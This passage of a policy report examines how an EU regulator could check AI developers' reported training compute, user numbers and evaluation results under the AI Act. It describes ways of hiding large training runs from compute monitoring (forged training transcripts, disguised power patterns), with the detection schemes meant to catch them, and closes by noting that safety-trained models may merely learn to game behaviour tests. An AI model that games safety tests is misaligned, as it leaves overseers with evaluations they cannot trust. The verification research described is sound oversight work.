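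Peak speed is easy to get wrong because it depends on the number format. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and many run about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision. A developer that trained in 8-bit but took the 16-bit speed from the data sheet could therefore report about half the true total. Epoch AI ran into this problem with MedBERT, a small medical language model. Its developers didn't state the number format or whether they had used the chip's specialised circuits, and those details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

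### Counting from the model and its data

A language model processes its training data token by token. For each token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. This makes six operations per parameter per token. The fictional model has 400 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 26 trillion tokens:

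6 × 400 billion × 26 trillion ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula depends on two numbers that sound simple, and a template would have to define both of them carefully.

The number of parameters can mean all of a model's parameters or only those it uses for each token. In a "dense" model, the two numbers are the same. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts. If the fictional model had 400 billion parameters but used only 50 billion of them per token, its training compute would be 0.78 × 10^25 FLOP, below the EU threshold. Epoch AI uses the active parameters for such models. The Commission offers the shortcut only for some dense models and expects developers of other models to count the operations in each pass through the model. A single field for parameters is therefore not enough to recalculate training compute.

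The number of tokens can mean the size of the dataset or the number of tokens the model processed, which is larger if the developer used the data more than once. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained for 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so it processed about 10 trillion tokens. If its developer calculated compute from the size of the dataset, the result would be too low by a factor of 164.

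The reported figure also depends on what counts as one operation. Chips often carry out a multiplication and an addition in one combined step. Epoch AI counts that step as two operations, and the factor of six is based on the same count. A developer that counts it as one operation reports half as much compute for the same training run.

### Why the two results should agree

The hardware method uses data-centre records and the architecture method uses model records, which different teams keep for different reasons. To understate its total convincingly, a developer would have to change both sets of records so that they still matched.

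Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence if the developer derived one result from the other. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing the architecture method's result by the number of operations the chips could have done at full speed. A developer that uses this percentage in the hardware formula will always get the architecture method's result back.

A regulator can avoid the problem by asking for the number of chips and the training time, and calculating the utilisation on its own. At full speed, the 20,000 chips could have performed 1.56 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The architecture method gives 6.2 × 10^25, so the implied utilisation is 40%, which is normal. If the developer had claimed to use only 10 trillion tokens, the total would have been 2.4 × 10^25 and the implied utilisation 15%. The regulator should then ask the developer to explain the unused capacity.

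Unusual utilisation can have innocent explanations, such as hardware failures or other jobs on the same chips. Epoch AI left utilisation out of its main analysis of why training compute has grown because it found the data too poor. A regulator that collected the same few fields from every developer would soon have better data and could see which values were unusual.

### Records that a regulator could compare

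The fictional run would leave traces in several places outside the developer's report to the regulator.

| Record | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster logs | 20,000 chips running one job for 90 days | Whether the developer edited the logs |
| Cloud provider's bill | 43.2 million chip-hours | What the chips did in those hours |
| Chip purchases | The most compute the developer could have used | How it divided its chips between jobs |
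| Electricity use | Demand of up to about 27.5 megawatts | Which job used the electricity |

Cluster logs are the most detailed of these, because the software that assigns jobs to chips records when each job started and stopped, but the developer controls them. A cloud provider's bill comes from another company, which would take a risk by falsifying its own accounts. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill for this run would be about $86 million, and a payment of that size would also appear in the developer's accounts. A developer that trains in its own data centre has invoices for the chips instead.

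Purchase records set an upper limit on a developer's training compute, so they are most useful for ruling developers out. At 50% utilisation, 1,000 of these chips would take about 230 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. A company that owns only 200 and rents none would need more than three years.

Epoch AI estimates power by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated power, then by 1.82 for the rest of the server equipment and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. With chips rated at 700 watts, the fictional run needs up to 27.5 megawatts, or about 59 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. Annex XI of the AI Act already requires developers to document training time and energy consumption. If this developer had recorded only 15 gigawatt-hours, either the energy figure or the number of chips would probably be wrong. Developers may measure energy in different ways for some time, because the Commission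 gave further rules on energy reporting a low priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

### What outsiders can estimate

Epoch AI publishes a list of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It finds candidates by searching recent releases from developers with enough hardware, high scorers on public leaderboards and popular downloads. It believes another 22 models are below the threshold but can't confidently rule them out. The newest entries on the list date from about the middle of 2025, so the real number is now higher.

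When a developer has published enough details, Epoch AI uses the same two methods as the Commission. For other language models, it often estimates compute from scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute the model in question probably needed. It then takes the median of the estimates across all the benchmarks.

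Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models with known totals and found that the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24. In its wider database, Epoch AI expects 90% of true values to fall within a factor of 3 of the estimate when it is labelled "confident", 10 when "likely" and 31 when "speculative".

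Epoch AI describes nine of its estimates for the 33 models on the list as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. It took only one total, for Inflection-2, directly from a developer's announcement. Developers' own figures only need to be accurate to within 30%, so outside estimates are much too rough to check an honest return. They can still expose a figure that is ten times too low and help a regulator notice a developer that should have notified it but has not.

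Checking each model separately will become harder as the number of models grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The EU threshold is ten times lower. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it.

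### Proving what the chips did

All the records above depend on some company's honesty. Researchers have proposed ways to check a training run without relying on it, mostly with international agreements in mind. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out one of the most complete designs, which works in four steps:

1. At random moments, the built-in software on each chip takes a snapshot of the part of the model in the chip's memory. It stores a hash of the snapshot, a short code that matches only that exact content.
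2. The developer keeps a "training transcript", made up of the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved at intervals.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of who owns which chips, and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to that snapshot. If the transcript is genuine, the inspectors can calculate the training compute from it.

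Inspectors would need to examine only a few chips to find a large run. If the fictional developer owns 100,000 chips, including the 20,000 in the run, a randomly chosen chip has a 20% chance of having taken part. Shavit assumes that each chip saves about one snapshot every ten days, which gives it a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. Each inspection therefore has a 19% chance of finding evidence of the run, and 11 inspections together have a 90% chance.

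Smaller runs are harder to find. Shavit calculated that detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP by a developer with the same number of chips would require 771 inspections a year. Worldwide monitoring at that scale would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Nobody has built the full system. Shavit presents it as a design with unsolved problems. For example, the software on a chip can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Many chips already in use also lack the necessary security features.

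The hardest part is checking that a transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. Researchers working on "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model, suggested repeating only parts of it. The inspector picks segments between neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint and compares the result with the later one. If the fictional run has 1,000 segments, repeating 20 of them would take the same cluster less than two days. If the developer had faked a tenth of the segments, the inspector would have an 88% chance of picking at least one fake.

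Two identical training runs on real chips produce slightly different results, so the inspector has to accept a close match. Other researchers have used this tolerance and other weaknesses to construct false transcripts that passed the original test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruder trick, in which the supposed training code overwrites the model with values prepared in advance. Shavit considers regulation a harder case than proof of learning, because a developer that wants to hide a run knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute on a fake than on the run itself.

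Recent work has made it harder to alter a training transcript later. In *OVIG* (2026), the two sides fix the order of the training data in advance. The developer publishes codes that commit it to its checkpoints, and only then learns which training intervals a committee will repeat. Shavit had suggested a similar commitment, but saw no obvious way to extend it to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own data during training.

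Other researchers have built systems that record training as it happens. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working prototype that issues a signed record of the data, settings and resulting model. So far it handles only fairly simple tasks, such as sorting images into categories. Mathematical proofs of training are also still at the prototype stage, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field.

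### Proving that a large run did not happen

A developer that says it is below the threshold could support that claim by accounting for everything its chips did, since it has no large run to show an inspector. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each chip to issue receipts for its work. If the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity and none belongs to a large training run, there was no such run.

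The accounts would have to be nearly complete. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of the fictional chips can perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If 5% of those operations are missing from the receipts, the gap is 1.6 × 10^25, enough to train a model above the EU threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests the alternative of grouping chips into small pods with slow outside connections. The pods could not share results quickly enough to train a large model together, so inspectors could leave them out of the accounts.

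A chip's power use can reveal an undeclared training run because training draws power in a different pattern from ordinary use. The simplest way to see the pattern is to read the chip's own sensors, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) did once a second in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. But the developer controls the software that reports those readings and could forge them.

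Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this weakness by clamping a separate probe around a chip's power cables. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, ordinary AI use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried disguising training as ordinary use, most successfully by mixing brief updates to a small part of the model with a lot of ordinary use. Their improved detector at first caught this disguise only 48–88% of the time, but caught it at least 98% of the time after they added a rule for detecting a short dip in power. They tested only one chip and models of up to 21 billion parameters.

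An inspector is more likely to have a power meter at the entrance to a data centre than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a rhythm in power use that appears about once a second in large training runs, as thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. Their method found at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. A developer could hide the rhythm for much of the time by varying the work in each step, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

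These results come from simulated power data, and other machinery whose power draw has a similar rhythm can set off a false alarm. The method could still make cheating expensive with fairly simple equipment. It detects training but doesn't count operations, so an inspector who knows how many chips ran, and for how long, would still have to assume a utilisation rate to estimate the total.

### How a total can come out too low

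A developer could understate its total by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. The fictional run could be reported as seven runs of about 0.89 × 10^25 FLOP, each below the EU threshold. The Commission's rule about existing weights forbids this by requiring the seventh run's total to include the compute of the first six. To enforce the rule, a regulator needs to know whether a run started from new weights. Shavit suggests requiring developers to start every run from random weights generated from a short code, so that an inspector can generate the same weights and compare them.

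A developer can use distillation to keep a capable model below the threshold without breaking any rule. Suppose the fictional developer uses its 400-billion-parameter model to write 5 trillion tokens of private training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then trains a new 30-billion-parameter model on those tokens and 15 trillion others, which takes another 0.36 × 10^25 and brings the new model's total to 0.76 × 10^25. The 6.2 × 10^25 that went into the larger model doesn't count, although the new model may have inherited much of its ability. The Commission can still designate the new model under Annex XIII, but it can't rely on the compute figure to find the model.

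Developers can easily undercount the compute used in reinforcement learning by accident. The model attempts many problems, and the developer trains it further on the attempts that score well. If the fictional model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and its developer trains it on 4 trillion of them, generating the attempts takes 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the training takes 0.96 × 10^25. Together they add 28% to the original total. A developer that puts only the 4 trillion tokens into the usual formula omits the compute used to generate the attempts, which is nearly half of the addition. Chips usually run at lower utilisation when they generate text, so a developer using the hardware method has to calculate that period separately.

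### When a correct total is a poor guide to ability

A model can also perform better without further training if it spends more computation on each answer, for example by working through a problem at length before it replies. This computation does not count as training compute, so two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how long their developers let them work. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test results.

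Better training methods also weaken the link between compute and capability. According to a comment quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, many models now probably exceed the EU threshold, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reached frontier capabilities with less compute. If the Commission raised the threshold, it would deal with fewer ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones. Compute remains useful as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test.

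### What a rival would learn from a published total

If the Commission published 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the fictional model, a rival would learn roughly how large the training run was and could guess what it cost. It could also compare the total with the model's test results. If its own model needed twice as much compute to reach the same scores, it would know that the other developer had found a more efficient method, but not what the method was.

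Total training compute alone doesn't reveal the size of the model or of its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 52 trillion tokens has the same total as one with 400 billion parameters trained on 26 trillion. A rival might narrow down the model's size from its price and speed, since a model with fewer active parameters is usually cheaper and faster to run. The rival would still learn nothing about where the data came from or how the developer selected it.

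Some developers already publish more than the total compute used to train a model. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B from its parameter count and dataset size. When a developer publishes little, its rivals can make the same rough estimates as Epoch AI, so an official total would mainly make those estimates more precise.

As with the list of models, the Commission would reveal less by waiting to publish until the model is on the market. A breakdown of the compute would be more sensitive than the total. If a rival saw that a developer had moved a third of its compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, it would have a strong hint about what to try next.

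## User numbers as a reported figure

A developer may not know how many people use its model. It can count the accounts on its own chatbot, but banks and schools may build the model into products such as help desks and homework tools, whose users never sign up with the developer. Training compute is uncertain too, but the training at least runs in data centres the developer owns or rents.

### What the AI Act counts

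Annex XIII of the Artificial Intelligence Act contains two criteria about users. The first is whether a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Commission must presume once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The second is the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

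The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 of them is about one in 3,000. Any widely sold model will probably pass that mark, which makes it a poor way to tell a popular model from a dominant one. Passing it doesn't oblige the developer to notify anyone.

Who counts as a user depends on the exact wording of the criteria. A business that has signed up but never sends the model a request seems to count, because the developer has made the model available to it. Someone who uses a chatbot without an account does not count as a registered end user. The end-user criterion does not specify a location, so as written it includes users in Brazil as well as Belgium.

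Whoever does the counting still has to decide:

- whether an account counts if its owner last used it two years ago, or only if the owner used it this month or today;
- whether free accounts count, and whether a company with 500 staff accounts is one business user or 500;
- whether to include people who reach the model through another firm's product;
- how to treat downloads of open-weight models, which anyone can copy and run on their own computers;
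- whether an AI agent with its own account is a user.

Download counts are a poor substitute for user counts. A single download may serve every hospital in a region or one student who tries the model once, and some companies' software downloads the same files again each time it restarts. People can often download a model without registering, so a model that runs on a million computers could have no registered users, if the term is read literally.

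AI agents can make user counts too high or too low. Counting accounts gives 20 users when one employee runs 20 agents with separate logins, but only one user when a thousand staff put their questions to a single company agent.

### One model, three totals

The fictional 400-billion-parameter model from the previous section has now been out for some time, and people in the EU have opened 60 million accounts on the developer's chatbot. In an average month, 24 million of those accounts are active, and 35 million people use the model through other firms' products, including 5 million who also use the chatbot. For simplicity, this example assumes that each account belongs to a different person.

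| Definition | Users in the EU |
|---|---|
| Registered accounts on the developer's chatbot | 60 million |
| Accounts active on the chatbot in an average month | 24 million |
| People who use the model in an average month through any product | 54 million |

Registered accounts are closest to the wording of Annex XIII, but the total for all products is a better measure of reach. A developer that wanted to look small could defend the 24 million figure as the number of people who actually use its service.

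The developer can't work out the 54 million alone. Even if every firm that builds on the model reported its number of users, the developer would get 59 million by adding them up, because it wouldn't know which 5 million people it had counted twice.

The business criterion has the same problem. If 7,000 EU companies buy access from the developer, 8,000 buy it through a cloud provider and 1,000 do both, the model has 14,000 business users. A developer that counted only its own contracts would report 7,000 and stay below the threshold for the presumption.

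### How the EU counts users of online services

The EU has already settled some of these questions for websites and apps. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly active recipients in the EU at least once every six months. The Commission can designate a service as "very large" if it has 45 million or more, about a tenth of the EU's population. Such a service must assess the risks it creates for society, pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

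A person doesn't need an account to count as a "recipient". Viewing what a platform shows is enough, as is entering a query in a search engine and seeing the results. According to Pinsent Masons, Recital 77 of the DSA gives some guidance on the term, and the Commission published more in 2023. The recital allows firms to exclude bots if they can identify them without tracking people further. That rule suited programs that copy web pages, but it fits less well with AI agents searching on a person's behalf.

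The six-month average makes window-dressing difficult. A service with 46 million recipients in each of five months and 40 million in the sixth still averages 45 million, which meets the threshold. Banks can gain much more from a temporary drop at year-end.

Some services are very close to the threshold. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) listed the gaming platform Roblox with 46.6 million users and the pornography site XNXX with exactly 45 million. A service can also lose its designation, as the video-chat site Stripchat did in May 2025.

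Services below the threshold often reveal very little. The photo library Pexels published only that it averaged fewer than 45 million monthly users in the first half of 2026. A reader can't tell from this whether it had 2 million or 44 million, or whether it is growing towards designation.

### The challenges to designation

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, disputed the Commission's count of its users. It sells its own stock and also lets outside sellers offer goods through a "Partner Programme". It is an online platform under the DSA only because of the programme, the one part of its business that hosts other people's information. The Commission counted more than 83 million monthly recipients, while Zalando claimed about 30 million, based on the value of the programme's sales.

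Sales are a poor measure of how many people saw the outside sellers' information, since many shoppers look without buying. Zalando also couldn't tell who had seen it and who hadn't. For some products it used the same page for every seller, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. On 3 September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled that the Commission could treat all 83 million people as exposed to it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025).

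Zalando's chief executive, Robert Gentz, complained that the Commission had counted visitors for Zalando but users for other companies, as Pinsent Masons reported. After the ruling, Zalando told Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common counting method led to uneven application of the law. It appealed in November 2025. It argues, among other things, that the judges wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

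The complaint about uneven counting is reasonable, but the ruling gives firms a useful incentive to keep records, because a firm that can't support a lower figure may have to accept the higher one. If the Commission took this approach to AI models, the fictional developer would have to report 59 million users until it could show which 5 million it had counted twice.

Amazon challenged the rule rather than its user count, arguing that the extra duties for very large marketplaces violated fundamental rights, including the freedom to run a business and the protection of confidential information. The General Court dismissed the case on 19 November 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025), the General Court found the threshold neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate, because a platform with more than 45 million users can expose many people to illegal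 content. Reuters' *EU court dismisses Amazon's request to scrap EU tech label* (2025) reported that Amazon said it would appeal.

### Who may decide how to count

Meta and TikTok won their cases over the yearly fee that very large services pay the Commission to cover the cost of supervising them. Each service's fee must be proportionate to its number of recipients. The fees charged in 2025 came to €54.8 million.

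Splitting a bill by user numbers requires comparable figures in a way that applying a threshold doesn't, because each service's figure affects what the others pay. If two services with 100 million and 50 million recipients split €30 million in proportion to size, they pay €20 million and €10 million. If the smaller one adopts a narrower definition and reports 25 million, its share falls to €6 million and the larger one pays €24 million. Similarly, when one bank reports lower figures, other banks' G-SIB scores rise.

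For the 2023 fees, the Commission decided that it couldn't reliably compare the companies' own figures because the companies had used different methods and data sources, and some claimed confidentiality. So it estimated every service's recipients with one method, using data from SensorTower and Similarweb, which measure traffic to apps and websites. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the companies' figures and asked for more information where they were incomplete.

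In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted the idea of a common method and the use of outside data. But it ruled that the Commission should have set out the method in a delegated act rather than in an annex to each fee decision. A delegated act is a more formal kind of rule, on which the Commission must consult national experts and to which the European Parliament and the Council can object. The court was not persuaded by the Commission's argument that it might have to update a detailed method every year. It also held that "active recipient" must have the same meaning for fees as for designation.

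The court annulled the decisions on 10 September 2025 but kept them in effect for up to 12 months after its judgment becomes final, so that the Commission could keep the fees while it adopted a proper rule. The Commission has appealed in both cases. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) listed 11 court cases over the fees that were pending at the end of March, including challenges from Google, Amazon and Zalando.

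These rulings suggest how the Commission could avoid a similar dispute under the AI Act, though they don't interpret that Act. Article 52 lets the Commission specify and update the Annex XIII criteria through a delegated act. If it defined "registered end user" in such an act before designating a model because of its reach, the developer would find it much harder to argue that the Commission had invented the counting method for that case.

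### What OpenAI reports about ChatGPT

OpenAI publishes a DSA figure for ChatGPT search, the chatbot's web search feature. Search Engine Land reported that the feature had an average of 41.3 million monthly recipients in the EU in the six months to 31 March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous period. Six months later the figure was 120.4 million. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported around 159 million in April 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure, about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, which is more than four times the threshold.

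The service went from just below the threshold to well above it in one reporting period. A yearly return like the one for banks might not have shown the change for many months.

The Commission took most of a year to act on the figure of 120.4 million users. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) called the case on numbers unambiguous and said the real difficulty was that the law did not make clear whether a service that writes an answer instead of listing links is a search engine. In April a Commission spokesman said that language models needed case-by-case analysis, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026).

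On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive this status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission described ChatGPT as a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine partly because it searches the web. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties. For the designation, the Commission relied on OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million users. According to PPC Land, the Commission notes on its website that companies supply these figures and that publishing them doesn't mean it accepts how they counted.

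This decision concerns a service under the DSA. It doesn't classify any of OpenAI's models under the AI Act, and the user figure would be hard to reuse for that purpose. The figure covers search in ChatGPT, so it leaves out people who use the chatbot only to write or translate and people who use OpenAI's models through other companies' products. Because ChatGPT runs on more than one model, the total also doesn't show how many people used any particular one. OpenAI warns readers not to rely on the figure for other purposes.

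A product's reported user number can depend heavily on which of its features are counted. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 based on 51.7 million users of Channels, a feature for broadcasting messages to the public. Far more Europeans use WhatsApp for private messaging, but that use didn't count towards the figure.

### How a regulator could check the figure

Server logs are the most direct evidence, because a developer's computers record each request and usually the account that sent it. The developer controls these logs, but a regulator can check them against other figures. If the fictional chatbot's 24 million active accounts send 1.44 billion requests a month, each account sends 60 on average. If the developer claimed only 2.4 million accounts for the same traffic, the average would be 600 a month, or 20 a day. Heavy use by AI agents could explain that average, but the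 regulator would have good reason to ask the developer about it.

Logs are weaker evidence of how many people use a model. Someone who uses a phone and a laptop without signing in may look like two people, while a family that shares an account looks like one. A regulator could accept some error if every developer handled these cases the same way.

Payment records cover fewer users, but banks and card companies keep their own records of each payment, and a billing address usually shows the customer's country. Business customers in the EU often give the seller a VAT number, which a regulator can look up in an official register. The threshold of 10,000 business users is therefore much easier to check than the number of end users, at least for customers who pay the developer directly. For those who pay a cloud provider, the regulator would need that provider's records too.

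SensorTower and Similarweb can estimate traffic without the developer's help and can apply the same method to every company. But they measure website visits and app use. When a bank's help desk sends a customer's question to a model, the customer has visited only the bank's website. For the fictional model, outside measurement could help check the count of 24 million chatbot users, but it would miss most of the other 30 million.

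### What developers tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first file a registration statement describing its business and finances. Once the statement takes effect, investors can sue over anything materially false in it, usually without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The company therefore has a strong reason to check its numbers, including those it would like to exaggerate.

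Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the 12 months to 30 September, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers brought in the other 26%.

The 40 million figure probably counts only paying customers and excludes people with free accounts. If $26.1 billion is 74% of revenue, the remaining 26% is about $9.2 billion. Divided among 40 million customers, that is about $230 a year each, or $19 a month, which is a believable average for people and small businesses with basic subscriptions.

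A regulator still couldn't copy the figures into an Annex XIII return. A customer may be one person or a company with 50,000 employees, and a worldwide total doesn't show how many business customers are in the EU. The auditor's opinion covers the financial statements, so auditors check revenue more closely than the number of customers.

Legal liability doesn't prevent honest mistakes. In April 2022 Twitter, then a listed company, disclosed that it had overstated its daily users for three years, by up to 1.9 million. When someone used one of several linked accounts, Twitter had counted all the linked accounts as active. The error was less than 1% of the total, and the company published restated figures.

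A regulator can also make use of a developer's conflicting interests. Investors like to see many users, but a high count may bring extra duties, so a developer risks contradicting itself if it reports a high number to investors and a low one to the regulator. A loose definition of "user" lets it report both without contradiction. The fictional developer could truthfully tell investors that it had 60 million registered users and tell the Commission that 24 million people used its chatbot each month.

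### How sensitive the figure is

The total number of users is probably the least sensitive of the three AI indicators. Companies often announce it themselves when it is high. It doesn't reveal how a developer trained its model, and knowing that ChatGPT search has 185.6 million recipients in the EU doesn't help a rival build a better search engine. The DSA has also required large online services, including direct competitors, to publish such totals since 2023.

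Some companies still have reason to object, since a low or falling number may put off customers and investors. This may be why a service would publish only that it is "below 45 million". A legal deadline also stops a company from waiting for a good month to publish. A disappointing total may be embarrassing, but it is not a trade secret in the way that a training method is.

Breakdowns need more protection than totals. A rival could use the number of users by country to decide where to advertise, and the names of the largest customers to decide whom to approach. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing even one to a competitor could be expensive.

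Spending per user can reveal even more. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reported that users of Anthropic's enterprise service who don't write code spend under $75 a month on average. A competitor could use that figure to set its own price. Anthropic accepted this kind of risk to sell shares, but a regulator that only wants to measure a model's reach doesn't need to publish spending per user.

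## Evaluation results as a reported figure

Two laboratories can give the same model the same 200 questions and get quite different scores without either making a mistake, perhaps because one let the model search the web. By contrast, auditors who add up a bank's Level 3 assets under the same definition should get the same total, such as €25 billion.

Suppose a laboratory gives the fictional 400-billion-parameter model a 200-question test on handling dangerous viruses. With the safeguards off, the model answers every question and gets 124 right, or 62%. With the safeguards on, it refuses 80 questions and gets 72 of the other 120 right. The developer could report the second result as 36%, counting refusals as wrong answers, or as 60%, leaving them out. The 62% matters most for the EU's classification, because the Commission disregards refusal training when it decides whether a model has systemic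 risk. Developers often test without safeguards already. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running cyber tests without the released safeguards as standard practice.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If each attempt at a task independently has a 20% chance of success, a model given ten attempts has an 89% chance of solving the task at least once. One developer could report 20% and another 89% for equally capable models. The higher figure may be the better guide to what a hacker could do, since a hacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

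### The same model at 75.7% and 87.5%

In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids. Chollet (2024), in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, reported two results on the same 100 puzzles. When o3 generated six answers to each puzzle and submitted the most common, it scored 75.7%. With 1,024 answers per puzzle it scored 87.5%, using about 172 times as much computation.

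When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the foundation tested that too, and it scored 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different version from the preview. OpenAI had also trained the preview on much of the public practice set for these puzzles. So a form that listed only the model's name and its ARC-AGI-1 score could truthfully give 53%, 75.7% or 87.5% for o3.

A regulator could ask for scores at two or three levels of spending, which would show how quickly a model's score rises with spending. Researchers haven't settled on a standard measure for this. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a survey of ways to compare AI agents whose performance changes with spending.

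### The fields that two results need in common

The most detailed published standard covers chemical and biological tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) has 28 criteria in six categories: the threat the test relates to, how its makers built and graded it, how the testers got the best performance out of the model, the model's results, human results on the same test, and the developer's conclusions.

The fields below draw on STREAM and on what went differently in the o3 tests. The entries are for the fictional model.

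| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version on sale since March, with identical weights |
| Test version | Version 2, all 200 questions |
| Prompts | Standard instructions, no worked examples |
| Tools | Web search and a program for running code |
| Budget | Up to 50,000 tokens per question |
| Attempts and scoring | One attempt per question |
| Safeguards | Off; any refusal counts as wrong |
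| Grading | Answer key, with an expert check of 40 answers |
| Result and margin of error | 62%, plus or minus 7 points |
| Human comparison | Specialists averaged 48% without the model |
| Tester and date | The developer's own staff, April |

A form also needs a way to mark missing answers. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report counted one missing response as negative in its summary of a small staff survey on the use of Anthropic's models. The bank workbook's "Confirmed zero" menu exists to prevent this kind of mistake.

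STREAM lists what developers should disclose about their tests but doesn't specify which tests to run, so two developers can meet every criterion and still report results that nobody can compare. The bank template goes further by defining what each number means, as does China's filing standard for chatbots, which sets the number of questions and the pass mark.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard, which did not yet exist when they were published. Each report gave useful details that the others left out, but all three gave too little information about example questions and the exact testing conditions. Without those conditions, an outsider can't tell whether a ten-point gap between two models' scores comes from the models or from their testing budgets.

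A regulator could prescribe one set-up, with the same prompts, tools and budget for every developer. But a model may then do badly because it works best with other tools. It would be safer to collect two scores, one under the prescribed set-up and one under the developer's best. The first would allow comparison between developers, and the second would come closer to the model's full ability.

### Leaked questions and chosen results

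A test becomes a less reliable measure of ability when its questions get into training data. Once someone posts the questions online, a developer that collects web text may train on them without noticing, and the model can then repeat answers it could not have worked out. Researchers can measure the effect by comparing scores on the original test with scores on new questions of the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote more than a thousand problems to match a popular arithmetic test. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the most advanced models of the time showed little or no drop.

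Keeping the questions secret helps, but those who fund or run the test may still have access to them. OpenAI funded the hard mathematics test FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, so Epoch AI, which runs the test, withholds some to check for an unfair advantage. A developer can also train its model on very similar tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, makes this point about tests of whether models behave safely, writing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to game the tests.

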